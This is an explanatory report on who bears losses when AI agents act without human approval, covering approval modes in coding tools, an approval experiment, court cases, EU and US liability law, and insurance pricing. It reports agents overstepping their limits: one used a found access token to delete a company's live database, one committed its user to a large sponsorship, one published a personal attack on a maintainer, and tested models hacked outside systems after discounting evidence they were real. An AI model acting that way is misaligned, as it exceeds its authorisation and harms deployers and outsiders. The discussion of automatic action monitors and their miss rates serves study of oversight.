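A person who moves to a control room may also lose the ability to prevent an accident but still be blamed for it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that systems with human oversight often fail in ways the person cannot control, and that British and European law focuses on some arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want. It recommends assigning legal responsibility according to how well each arrangement works, so that the person watching does not become a scapegoat.

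## AI agents: who bears the loss, and where approval has been dropped

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little or no step-by-step approval. Removing the human operator means letting the agent act without waiting for a person's approval. The developer, the company that makes the system, chooses whether it asks for approval by default, and the deployer, the organisation or person that uses it, can usually change that setting.

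When customers approve each of an AI agent's actions without pay and bear the losses from mistakes, the developer is in much the same position as a carmaker whose customers watch the road. The break-even model therefore predicts that liability matters more for agents than it did for pilots or truck drivers.

### Four forms of oversight

The strictest form of approval covers each action separately. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, long worked this way by default. It showed the user each command and waited for permission to run it.

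A person can also approve only the risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a second program that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

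Under looser arrangements, the user either watches the agent and interrupts it when something goes wrong, much as a safety driver does in a robotaxi, or reviews the work only afterwards. Nuro, a self-driving company, leaves research agents running overnight and has people review the proposed code in the morning. Such a review prevents harm only if the work hasn't taken effect yet, as with code that someone must accept first. It comes too late for an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

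### What agents can do

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

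The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Neither number measures technical readiness. Both count successes, so a failure lowers the score equally whether the agent wrote a poor report or deleted a database. An agent that fails half its tasks harmlessly might be more ready to work alone than one that fails 1% of them and does serious damage. Readiness also depends on whether a person watching would have made the result safer, which neither number can show because both come from tests of agents working alone.

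Safety may be improving more slowly than these scores. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find that agents' capability has grown faster than their reliability, meaning their consistency, robustness and predictability. They also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Those fears concern technical readiness at least as much as liability.

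### Who pays under today's contracts

Developers usually sell software "as is" and disclaim liability in terms that customers can't negotiate. As Hyperdimensional explains, courts rejected such disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but they mostly still apply to software. According to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms of service, Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, and its terms for business developers disclaim liability for errors in automated actions. A court might not enforce all of these terms.

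Large customers can sometimes get better terms. Cloud companies already indemnify customers for low-risk uses. Hyperdimensional suggests that AI companies could do the same, offering more generous indemnity to a florist than to a hospital.

But contracts bind only the people who accept them. If a company's agent leaks a stranger's medical records, the stranger can sue both the company and the developer, whatever the two have agreed.

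#### Court cases

The best-known case involves a chatbot that could only answer questions. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* treats it as settled that agents are not legal persons and that the law therefore attributes their actions to their owners.

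The owner may not be the only party liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could proceed with a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide who was liable.

Suits against developers are harder to predict. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a developer was careless in testing, release or monitoring, which is difficult while there is no agreed standard of careful practice. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit also expects claims that developers failed to warn customers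 about what an autonomous agent might do.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes dividing the blame according to where an agent left the task its user authorised. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, a court could borrow the rules for independent contractors, which depend on who controlled the work. If the agent abandoned the task altogether, a court could compare it to an employee who leaves work to do something personal, for which the employer often isn't liable. The developer might then be liable for a defective product. The main evidence would be the log of what the user asked for and what the agent did.

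Yao's proposal would give developers a reason to keep asking for approval, because a user who clicks "approve" is on record as having authorised the action, even if they didn't read it. If liability decided when approval prompts were removed, we would expect developers to keep them long after they had stopped preventing accidents.

#### What Anthropic told investors

In the risk disclosures required for its planned public share sale, Anthropic warned in 2026 that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents, and that the legal framework is uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company is unsure how far its contracts would protect it.

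The version published on 26 October devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the document's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such documents, because investors can sue over an omission. The warning is therefore poor evidence of how much Anthropic expects to pay, but it suggests that the company can't rely on its disclaimers.

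In an interview that Hyperdimensional quotes, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the legal system probably the biggest limit on AI's power and said nobody can deploy AI without "someone indemnifying it as a human". Users and developers have since acted in ways that don't fit this view very well, at least in programming.

### Coding: most approvals are automatic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on how people supervise Claude Code. One study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints, covers all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A summary on jc-aiwiki gives the main rates:

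| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Letting every action through automatically | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupting the agent | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

For automatic approval, new users had fewer than 50 previous sessions and experienced users had at least 750. A turn is the agent's work between two user messages.

Both trends would make sense if users stopped approving each action and watched for trouble instead. But users who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automation from the start. The longest turns also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, though the typical turn still lasted 45 seconds. The growth did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users trust the agent with less freedom than it could handle.

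By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with approval prompts switched off. Where prompts still appeared, users approved 97% of them. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they were still willing to say no when the agent asked about something more important than a single command.

#### An experiment on approval

Anthropic then tested whether approval prompts prevent harm. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring, and the command never ran.

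| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. The testers also got worse with practice, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the automatic check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

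This is one of the few direct comparisons in any industry of a system with and without its operator. It suggests that approving each command adds very little safety once the automatic check is running. However, Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had nothing at stake. A programmer working on their own company's database might read the commands more carefully.

Real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the automatic check with artificial examples, and the check missed 7% of them even after improvements.

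On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individuals and small teams, and gave large customers more time to review the new default. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

#### Who bears the loss in coding

Under Anthropic's terms, the user bears the loss with or without approval prompts. Dropping the prompts barely changes how the contract divides losses, so if liability were the deciding factor, we would expect them to go once they stopped being useful. But dropping them also meant giving up a record of consent that might have helped Anthropic in court, weeks before news broke that it had warned investors about unpredictable claims. This is modest evidence against liability as the deciding factor.

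An employee can switch off an agent's approval prompts in a moment, but the employer often bears the loss from a mistake. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use agents without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge.

In April 2026 a coding agent was working on a test version of the software at PocketOS, a small company that serves car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent had a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. PocketOS, which had deployed the agent, bore the first loss, not the companies that made the agent and its model.

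As a rough calculation, suppose one proposed command in 10,000 is dangerous, reading a prompt takes five seconds, and a programmer's time costs $75 an hour. At the testers' catch rate, a programmer would have to read about 73,500 prompts to stop one dangerous command, which would take about 100 hours and cost about $7,700. Approval is worthwhile only if such a command would cost the programmer more than that on average. A lost customer database might cost that much, unlike an afternoon's lost edits. If someone else bore nine-tenths of the loss, the average harm would have to exceed $77,000 before a self-interested programmer would read the prompts.

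Reading time is a real burden for regular users, who spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to Anthropic.

### Payments and banking

Developers have been more cautious with money. When OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, it trained the agent to refuse banking transactions and to hand control back to the user to enter payment details. A payment protocol that Google announced later that year also lets users approve purchases in advance by signing limits, such as a maximum price, so the agent can buy without asking again.

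Agents can commit their users to payments without using their bank accounts. In a case Yao takes from the *New York Times*, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had let the agent act without his approval and he bore the loss, though the organisers also gave up most of what the agent had promised them.

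Responsibility is less clear when an agent moves money from an account. American law usually limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it quickly, and the bank covers the rest. But if a customer gives someone else the means to use the account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank they no longer are. Lawmakers wrote this rule for people, and a bank can't be sure a court would apply it to software.

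A bank has good reason to block an outside agent that it didn't choose but whose mistakes it may have to refund. Several large American banks did something similar in 2015, when they temporarily cut off budgeting services that logged in with customers' passwords. They cited security and the strain on their servers, so liability was at most one motive. Banks would also be cautious about letting agents make transfers, because customers can rarely recover a completed transfer, though they can often dispute a card payment.

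### Court filings

Lawyers can let AI write a court document, but in American federal courts a lawyer who represents a client must sign it, certifying that they made reasonable enquiries. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended the citations even after the other side and the judge couldn't find the decisions. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

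Other lawyers have since made similar mistakes. In May 2025 a lawyer defending Anthropic apologised to a court for citation errors that Claude had introduced while formatting references, according to a report in *The Register* that Currier (2025) reposted.

Lawyers sometimes fail to check citations even though they face fines and embarrassment and a good citation takes only minutes to look up, so bearing the loss is not enough to make people check. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) offers an explanation. In Spatola's experiments, people who got direct answers from a system relied on it more over time, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. A lawyer who comes to rely on a system in this way is still responsible for its errors but no longer reliably catches them.

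A lawyer stays involved in court filings because of the rule that a lawyer must sign them, which is a form of permission. Reversibility doesn't explain the signature either, since a lawyer can usually withdraw a false citation before a judge relies on it. The lawyers in *Mata* made things much worse by not withdrawing theirs.

### Customer service

Companies have let software answer customers on its own, even though *Moffatt* suggests that they will pay for its mistakes. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in 2024 that its AI assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. As with pilots and train drivers, replacing customer service employees shifts almost no liability. Most mistakes also cost little. Losing 50 cases like *Moffatt* a year, at C$812 each, would cost a company about C$41,000, roughly the pay of one employee.

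### Liability compared with reversibility

The pattern across these activities fits reversibility slightly better than liability:

| Activity | Approval of each action | Who bears most of the loss | Can someone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | Often dropped | Programmer or employer | Usually |
| Changing live systems | Still advised by Anthropic | Deployer and its customers | Not always |
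| Paying | Confirmation or preset limits | Customer, seller or bank | Card payments often, transfers rarely |
| Filing court documents | Lawyer must sign | Lawyer and client | Usually, if caught early |
| Answering customers | Often dropped | Company | Usually, with a refund |

Whether an action can be undone predicts the outcome in every row except court filings. Liability correctly predicts that approval is dropped in coding and customer service, where the same party bears the loss with or without it, and that payments are treated cautiously, since the loss there might move to a bank. It doesn't predict continued human review of changes to live systems, because the deployer bears the loss from those mistakes with or without a review.

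The first two rows make the best comparison because the same programmer may use the same agent under the same contract in both. The main difference between them is the possible damage, and Anthropic's advice differs too. But damage to a live system is also more likely to affect outsiders, who could sue, so even this comparison doesn't completely separate the two explanations.

### Agents that harmed outsiders

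Someone with no connection to an agent can't turn its approval steps on or off, and never agreed to its developer's terms. In February 2026 the volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected a contribution from an autonomous coding agent, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. According to Yao, its operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes and write blog posts with little instruction, and did not read the post before it appeared. The maintainer bore the harm to his reputation, while the operator saved a few minutes of reading and risked little unless the maintainer sued.

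The most serious cases came from the developers' own tests. Stan reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (August 2026) that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

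In these tests the developer was also the deployer, so there was no customer to blame and no contract with the victims to limit what they could claim. The companies still let the models act without approval, because the tests were meant to show what the models could do alone. The companies may have believed that the models couldn't reach anyone outside the tests.

Courts have only begun to consider who should pay. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks by the end of September. California also sued the company on 16 November. Blycha and colleagues report that the state's suit covers several alleged cyberattacks, including one in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards,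 and misled the public about safety.

Neither suit will necessarily settle what a developer owes when a customer's agent causes damage. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in the law, especially for developers. A Lawfare article expresses more confidence in existing law and argues that developers should usually be responsible because they are best placed to prevent the harm and can spread the cost through their prices.

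Criminal responsibility is even less certain. The Justice Department has long prosecuted people who break into companies' networks (ABC News, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). But the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, and apparently nobody at these companies meant to attack a real target. According to Brinsa, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on whoever wrote the instructions and granted the access.

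## Liability rules and insurance for AI agents

Lawmakers and courts can still choose who pays when an agent harms an outsider, and their choice affects whether firms keep a person reviewing what agents do. The deployer usually decides whether to keep that reviewer, so the important figure in the break-even model is how much a review would reduce the deployer's own accident costs.

### The main liability rules in one example

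Suppose a company's agent manages customer accounts, and an accident such as a leak of customer records would do $1,000,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 2% a year if the agent works alone and 1% if an employee reviews its riskier actions. The review costs $6,000 a year and prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so it is worth keeping. If a better agent has a risk of 1% with or without the review, the company should drop the review.

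The table gives the most the deployer would pay for the review under each rule, and what it would do as a result:

| Who pays for an accident | Review cuts the risk from 2% to 1% | Risk is 1% either way |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $10,000, keeps it | $0, drops it |
| Developer | $0, drops it | $0, drops it |
| Each pays half | $5,000, drops it | $0, drops it |
| Deployer, unless a person reviewed the action | $20,000, keeps it | $10,000, keeps it |

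Only deployer liability leads to the right decision in both cases.

If the developer pays for the harm, the deployer has no reason to spend money on a useful review. The developer still wants one, because dropping the review would add $10,000 to what it pays. It could require the review in its contract or charge more to customers who skip it, but it may not be able to tell whether a customer's employee reads what they approve.

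If the two companies share liability equally, the review saves each of them $5,000, so neither would pay its $6,000 cost alone, though both would gain from splitting it. The Institute for Law & AI has recommended joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from either company. That protects victims if one company is bankrupt, but contracts may still shift the cost afterwards. The institute therefore also suggests limiting how far powerful developers can use indemnities to avoid responsibility.

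The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the deployer pays only if skipping the review was careless. Under the Learned Hand formula, skipping it was careless in the first case, where spending $6,000 would have prevented $10,000 of harm, but not in the second. A court that applied the formula perfectly would give the deployer the same incentives as strict liability. But Htin expects that courts will struggle to define reasonable precautions for AI and will judge them with hindsight. A company that fears this might keep a useless reviewer as evidence of care.

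The last row shows a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets a condition, in this case that a person reviewed the agent's actions. With the better agent, the company would pay up to $10,000 a year for a reviewer who prevents no accidents, because having the reviewer means it doesn't have to pay for any accidents.

### When it helps to make the user liable

The example treats the agent's accuracy as fixed, but liability also affects how much a developer spends on improving it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models both decisions.

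In the model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action is worth *V* to the expert, but with probability *q* it does harm *H* to someone else, in which case the expert also suffers a reputational loss *d*. An AI recommends one of the two actions, and its recommendation is right when its information is sound and no better than chance otherwise. The expert can check the AI at a cost *k*, and the check detects unsound information with probability *m*. The developer can pay to make the AI more reliable, but customers can't see whether it has done so.

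The expert here is both deployer and operator. If the expert is liable and the risky action would be a bad bet without advice, checking can be worthwhile only if it is accurate enough for its cost:

*m/k ≥ q(H + d) / (V[q(H + d) − V])*

An expert who is liable for harm from the AI's mistakes checks its output exactly when checking is best for society. But the developer then has no reason to improve the AI, because it doesn't pay for the harm and customers won't pay for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may follow the AI without checking because the developer will pay for any mistake. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that expert liability can be the better rule only if it leads the expert to check.

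The best liability rule therefore changes as the technology improves. One of the paper's graphs uses *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2. With these values, a liable expert ignores the AI if its information is sound less than 14% of the time, checks it between 14% and 89%, and trusts it without checking above 89%. If the developer is liable, the expert never checks. Expert liability produces the larger total benefit until the AI's information is sound about 65% of the time. Above that, developer liability is better because the developer's investment is worth more than the lost checks.

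Good supervision can also lead developers to put less effort into accuracy. In the same example, a checking expert would catch four-fifths of the AI's errors, so a liable developer gains five times as much from each improvement in accuracy if nobody checks the AI.

De Chiara and colleagues also test a safe harbour under which the developer pays if the expert checked and the expert pays otherwise. This rule leads to too much checking. When the risky action is usually safe, some experts check only to pass on the liability, and those who are worse at finding errors are more likely to do this. An expert who finds an error and ignores it is still liable, so checking passes on liability most reliably for experts who rarely find errors.

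In the model, whether technical readiness decides when operators are removed depends on the expert's liability and reputation. A liable expert stops checking the AI once it is accurate enough, so readiness determines the timing. But an expert who is protected by law and has little reputation to lose stops checking no matter how accurate the AI is.

The model assumes a single developer, known risks, and parties who can always pay. Its AI also gives advice, whereas an agent acts. The case for developer liability depends on customers being unable to judge the AI's accuracy. If they could, expert liability would be best for dangerous actions at every level of accuracy, because customers would pay for improvements. Customers can learn something about agents' reliability from independent tests, so the switch to developer liability should probably come later than in the example.

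### The law in December 2026

#### Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will put more liability on developers. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes developers strictly liable for defects in software, including AI. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the directive also requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof too difficult, though the developer can try to disprove the presumption.

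Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for injuries and for damage to private property or data. A company whose agent deletes its business records has to rely on its contract or on other law. For the harms it covers, the directive raises the developer's share of liability whether or not a person was supervising, so the developer has little reason to insist on a nominal supervisor.

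A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in using or building AI had caused harm. The European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025 and has proposed no replacement. Claims against careless deployers therefore still depend mostly on each country's negligence law.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight directly, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary skills, training and authority.

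An amending law postponed both duties in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Once the duties apply, a deployer will need an overseer regardless of who would pay for an accident.

The duties may not make the overseer effective. Article 14 requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this bias can come from the deployer's organisation as well as the developer's design. A regulator would also struggle to prove that an overseer had trusted the system too much, because many of the decisions under oversight have no undisputed right answer.

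#### The United States

Yao explains that California's AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. If courts accepted that argument, a company could lower its liability by removing the person who might otherwise have been responsible. AB 316 prevents this, but it doesn't settle how the user and the developer should divide the loss.

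Congress has not passed a liability law for AI agents. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer would have to pay even if its customer had switched off every approval step, so it would have a reason to make those steps harder to switch off.

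Other proposals would also make it easier to sue developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to do so, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems and let private individuals and attorneys general sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on another Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, possibly including AB 316.

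The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield AI developers from liability if they publish details of how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The shield would apply when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the AI to serve a client, and the professional would remain responsible for checking it. Developers would therefore have a reason to keep a professional between their AI and the public even after the AI could work alone.

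### Promises to pay as proof of oversight

Customers often can't tell whether a firm keeps people who could catch its AI's mistakes. The firm can reassure them by promising to pay a large sum if its work fails, since such a promise would be expensive for a firm without those people. Bauer models how large the promised sum can be.

Suppose the work is worth $100,000 and the customer could prove only half of all failures. The firm would have to promise to pay at least $200,000 per proven failure to compensate the customer on average. If the customer checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, the check may repeat the model's mistakes, so the customer can prove fewer failures and the firm has to promise more. But the promised payment can't exceed what the firm could pay or what a court would enforce, and courts often refuse to enforce penalties far above the actual loss.

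Since 2015, English courts have allowed promised payments larger than the loss if they are in proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts could recognise maintaining human expertise as such an interest, but only if they see that promises of large payments distinguish firms that maintain it from firms that don't. Firms can use such promises only if they expect courts to enforce them. The law can therefore settle on either compensation alone or payments of several times the loss.

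Bauer estimates that the dividing line for England is 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdrew cover for so long that firms could no longer afford promises that large, courts would go back to enforcing only compensation, and would continue to do so even if the cover were restored. According to Bauer, American law allows only compensation in any case.

The model shows how an insurance exclusion could do lasting damage, but it is not a forecast. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose its parameters instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. Firms could also avoid most of the problem by drafting their contracts differently.

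### What insurers cover

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies, such as those for cyberattacks and professional errors, that neither mentioned nor excluded AI. Insurers had not priced this risk, and some have begun to exclude it, as malpractice insurers did with readings that no doctor had reviewed. Others sell policies that explicitly cover agents, with inconsistent terms.

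Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents and agreed on standards. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so this may be optimistic. They find strong demand, though. In one survey, over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated generative AI cover.

#### Setting a premium from an agent's records

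Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there are few claims for agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose using the records of what an agent did. Their method scores each action, mainly by whether anyone could undo it, and combines the scores with the value of the customer's exposed assets to estimate the loss. The premium is then:

*premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases*

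The first term covers ordinary claims plus a margin, *θ*. The second pays for the capital an insurer needs to survive rare, large losses.

In the earlier example, an agent working alone has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. An accident happens in 2% of years, so the worst 5% of years average a loss of $400,000. With no margin and *λ* at 0.3, one of the values Xu and colleagues test, the premium would be $140,000. A review that halved the risk would halve the premium to $70,000, so the company would pay up to $70,000 for a review that prevents only $10,000 of expected harm. An insurer with thousands of unrelated customers could charge much less, because their accidents would rarely coincide.

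Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real records from coding agents. On the simulated tasks, a single price for every customer differed from the estimated loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for a price based on the records. Under the single price, low-risk customers paid too much and left, which raised the price for those who stayed.

Xu and colleagues had no actual insurance claims, so they tested their prices against losses generated by their own rules. Prices based on the same information were likely to fit those losses well. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels they audited but could not confirm the dollar amounts. On real coding tasks, the score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The study is therefore better evidence that customers' risks differ greatly than that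 insurers can already price them. Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a fixed role and restricted permissions, because a general-purpose agent has no comparable history.

#### Why failures at the same time are hard to insure

Insurance works best when accidents are independent. If 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million accident, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will seldom see more than 130. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same AI model, and the risk is instead a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes every customer to have the accident. The average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer would have 10,000 claims, totaling $10 billion, in about one year out of 100 and none in the others. Adding customers would increase the loss in that year.

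Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, so agents are more likely than most insured risks to produce many claims at once. They recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier. The deployer would then have no cover for a fault that it could neither see nor fix. The model's developer could promise to pay for such faults, but it would also face all the claims at once.

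### Whether insurance replaces oversight

Supporters of clear liability argue that it allows safe automation to proceed. Xu and colleagues believe that organisations keep human approval partly so that someone is accountable. They think firms should use people where they reduce losses, not "as a default liability shield". If an insurer has agreed to pay, a company no longer needs an employee to take the blame. Insurers have also made earlier technologies safer. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards.

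One objection is that liability rules can produce supervisors who can't catch errors. Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to do a task they can't perform reliably is in effect requiring them to fail. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands, had such a task. Htin would make it negligent to put a person in charge of a system without designing it around human abilities, for example by showing when the AI is uncertain and training the person for its failures. In the example, a company whose reviewer prevents nothing would then not get the safe harbour. To judge whether the reviewer prevents anything, a court would need evidence such as records of how often the reviewer catches planted errors.

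The opposite objection is that insurance lets firms drop useful oversight. A company that pays the same premium with or without a reviewer saves $6,000 by dropping the review, even if the chance of an accident doubles. Xu and colleagues' results support this worry, since better pricing alone did not reduce the worst losses in their tests. On the real coding records, those losses fell by 72% only when the system also stepped in before risky actions, which it did in 18.8% of tasks.

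Insurance can therefore replace useless reviewers without removing useful ones, but only if the insurer can tell them apart and charge accordingly. Agents keep detailed records, which should make this easier than it is with doctors or drivers. But Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's of London underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Many insurers probably don't yet know enough to charge the right price.

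### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Liability has less effect on a firm that can't pay in full, like the firm with only $300,000 in the break-even model. Suppose an agent that helps run a power grid has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a reviewer who costs $100,000 a year would halve that chance. The reviewer would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year but would save an uninsured company worth $200 million only $10,000 a year. The company would drop the reviewer under any liability rule, even if damages were higher.

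A richer defendant would have reason to insist on the review. If a developer worth $5 billion were liable, the review would save it $250,000 a year. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect, because the insurer would want to prevent losses up to the policy's limit. Neither addresses harm beyond the developer's assets or the policy's limit.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurance markets to cover catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. They consider larger harms, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack, almost impossible to insure privately. For these, they suggest shared funds among AI developers, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, and government guarantees. These would help compensate victims, but an unconditional government guarantee would weaken a company's incentive to prevent harm, because taxpayers would bear the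 largest losses. No fund could compensate anyone for human extinction, which some experts fear from AI that escapes human control.

For harms this large, governments have to require permission in advance. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft and two rival bills would let the American government block dangerous models before anyone uses them. Htin cites a California proposal to require human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure. Such a rule would apply even if the company couldn't pay for the damage, but it would prevent a disaster only if the person giving approval could recognise a dangerous action in time.
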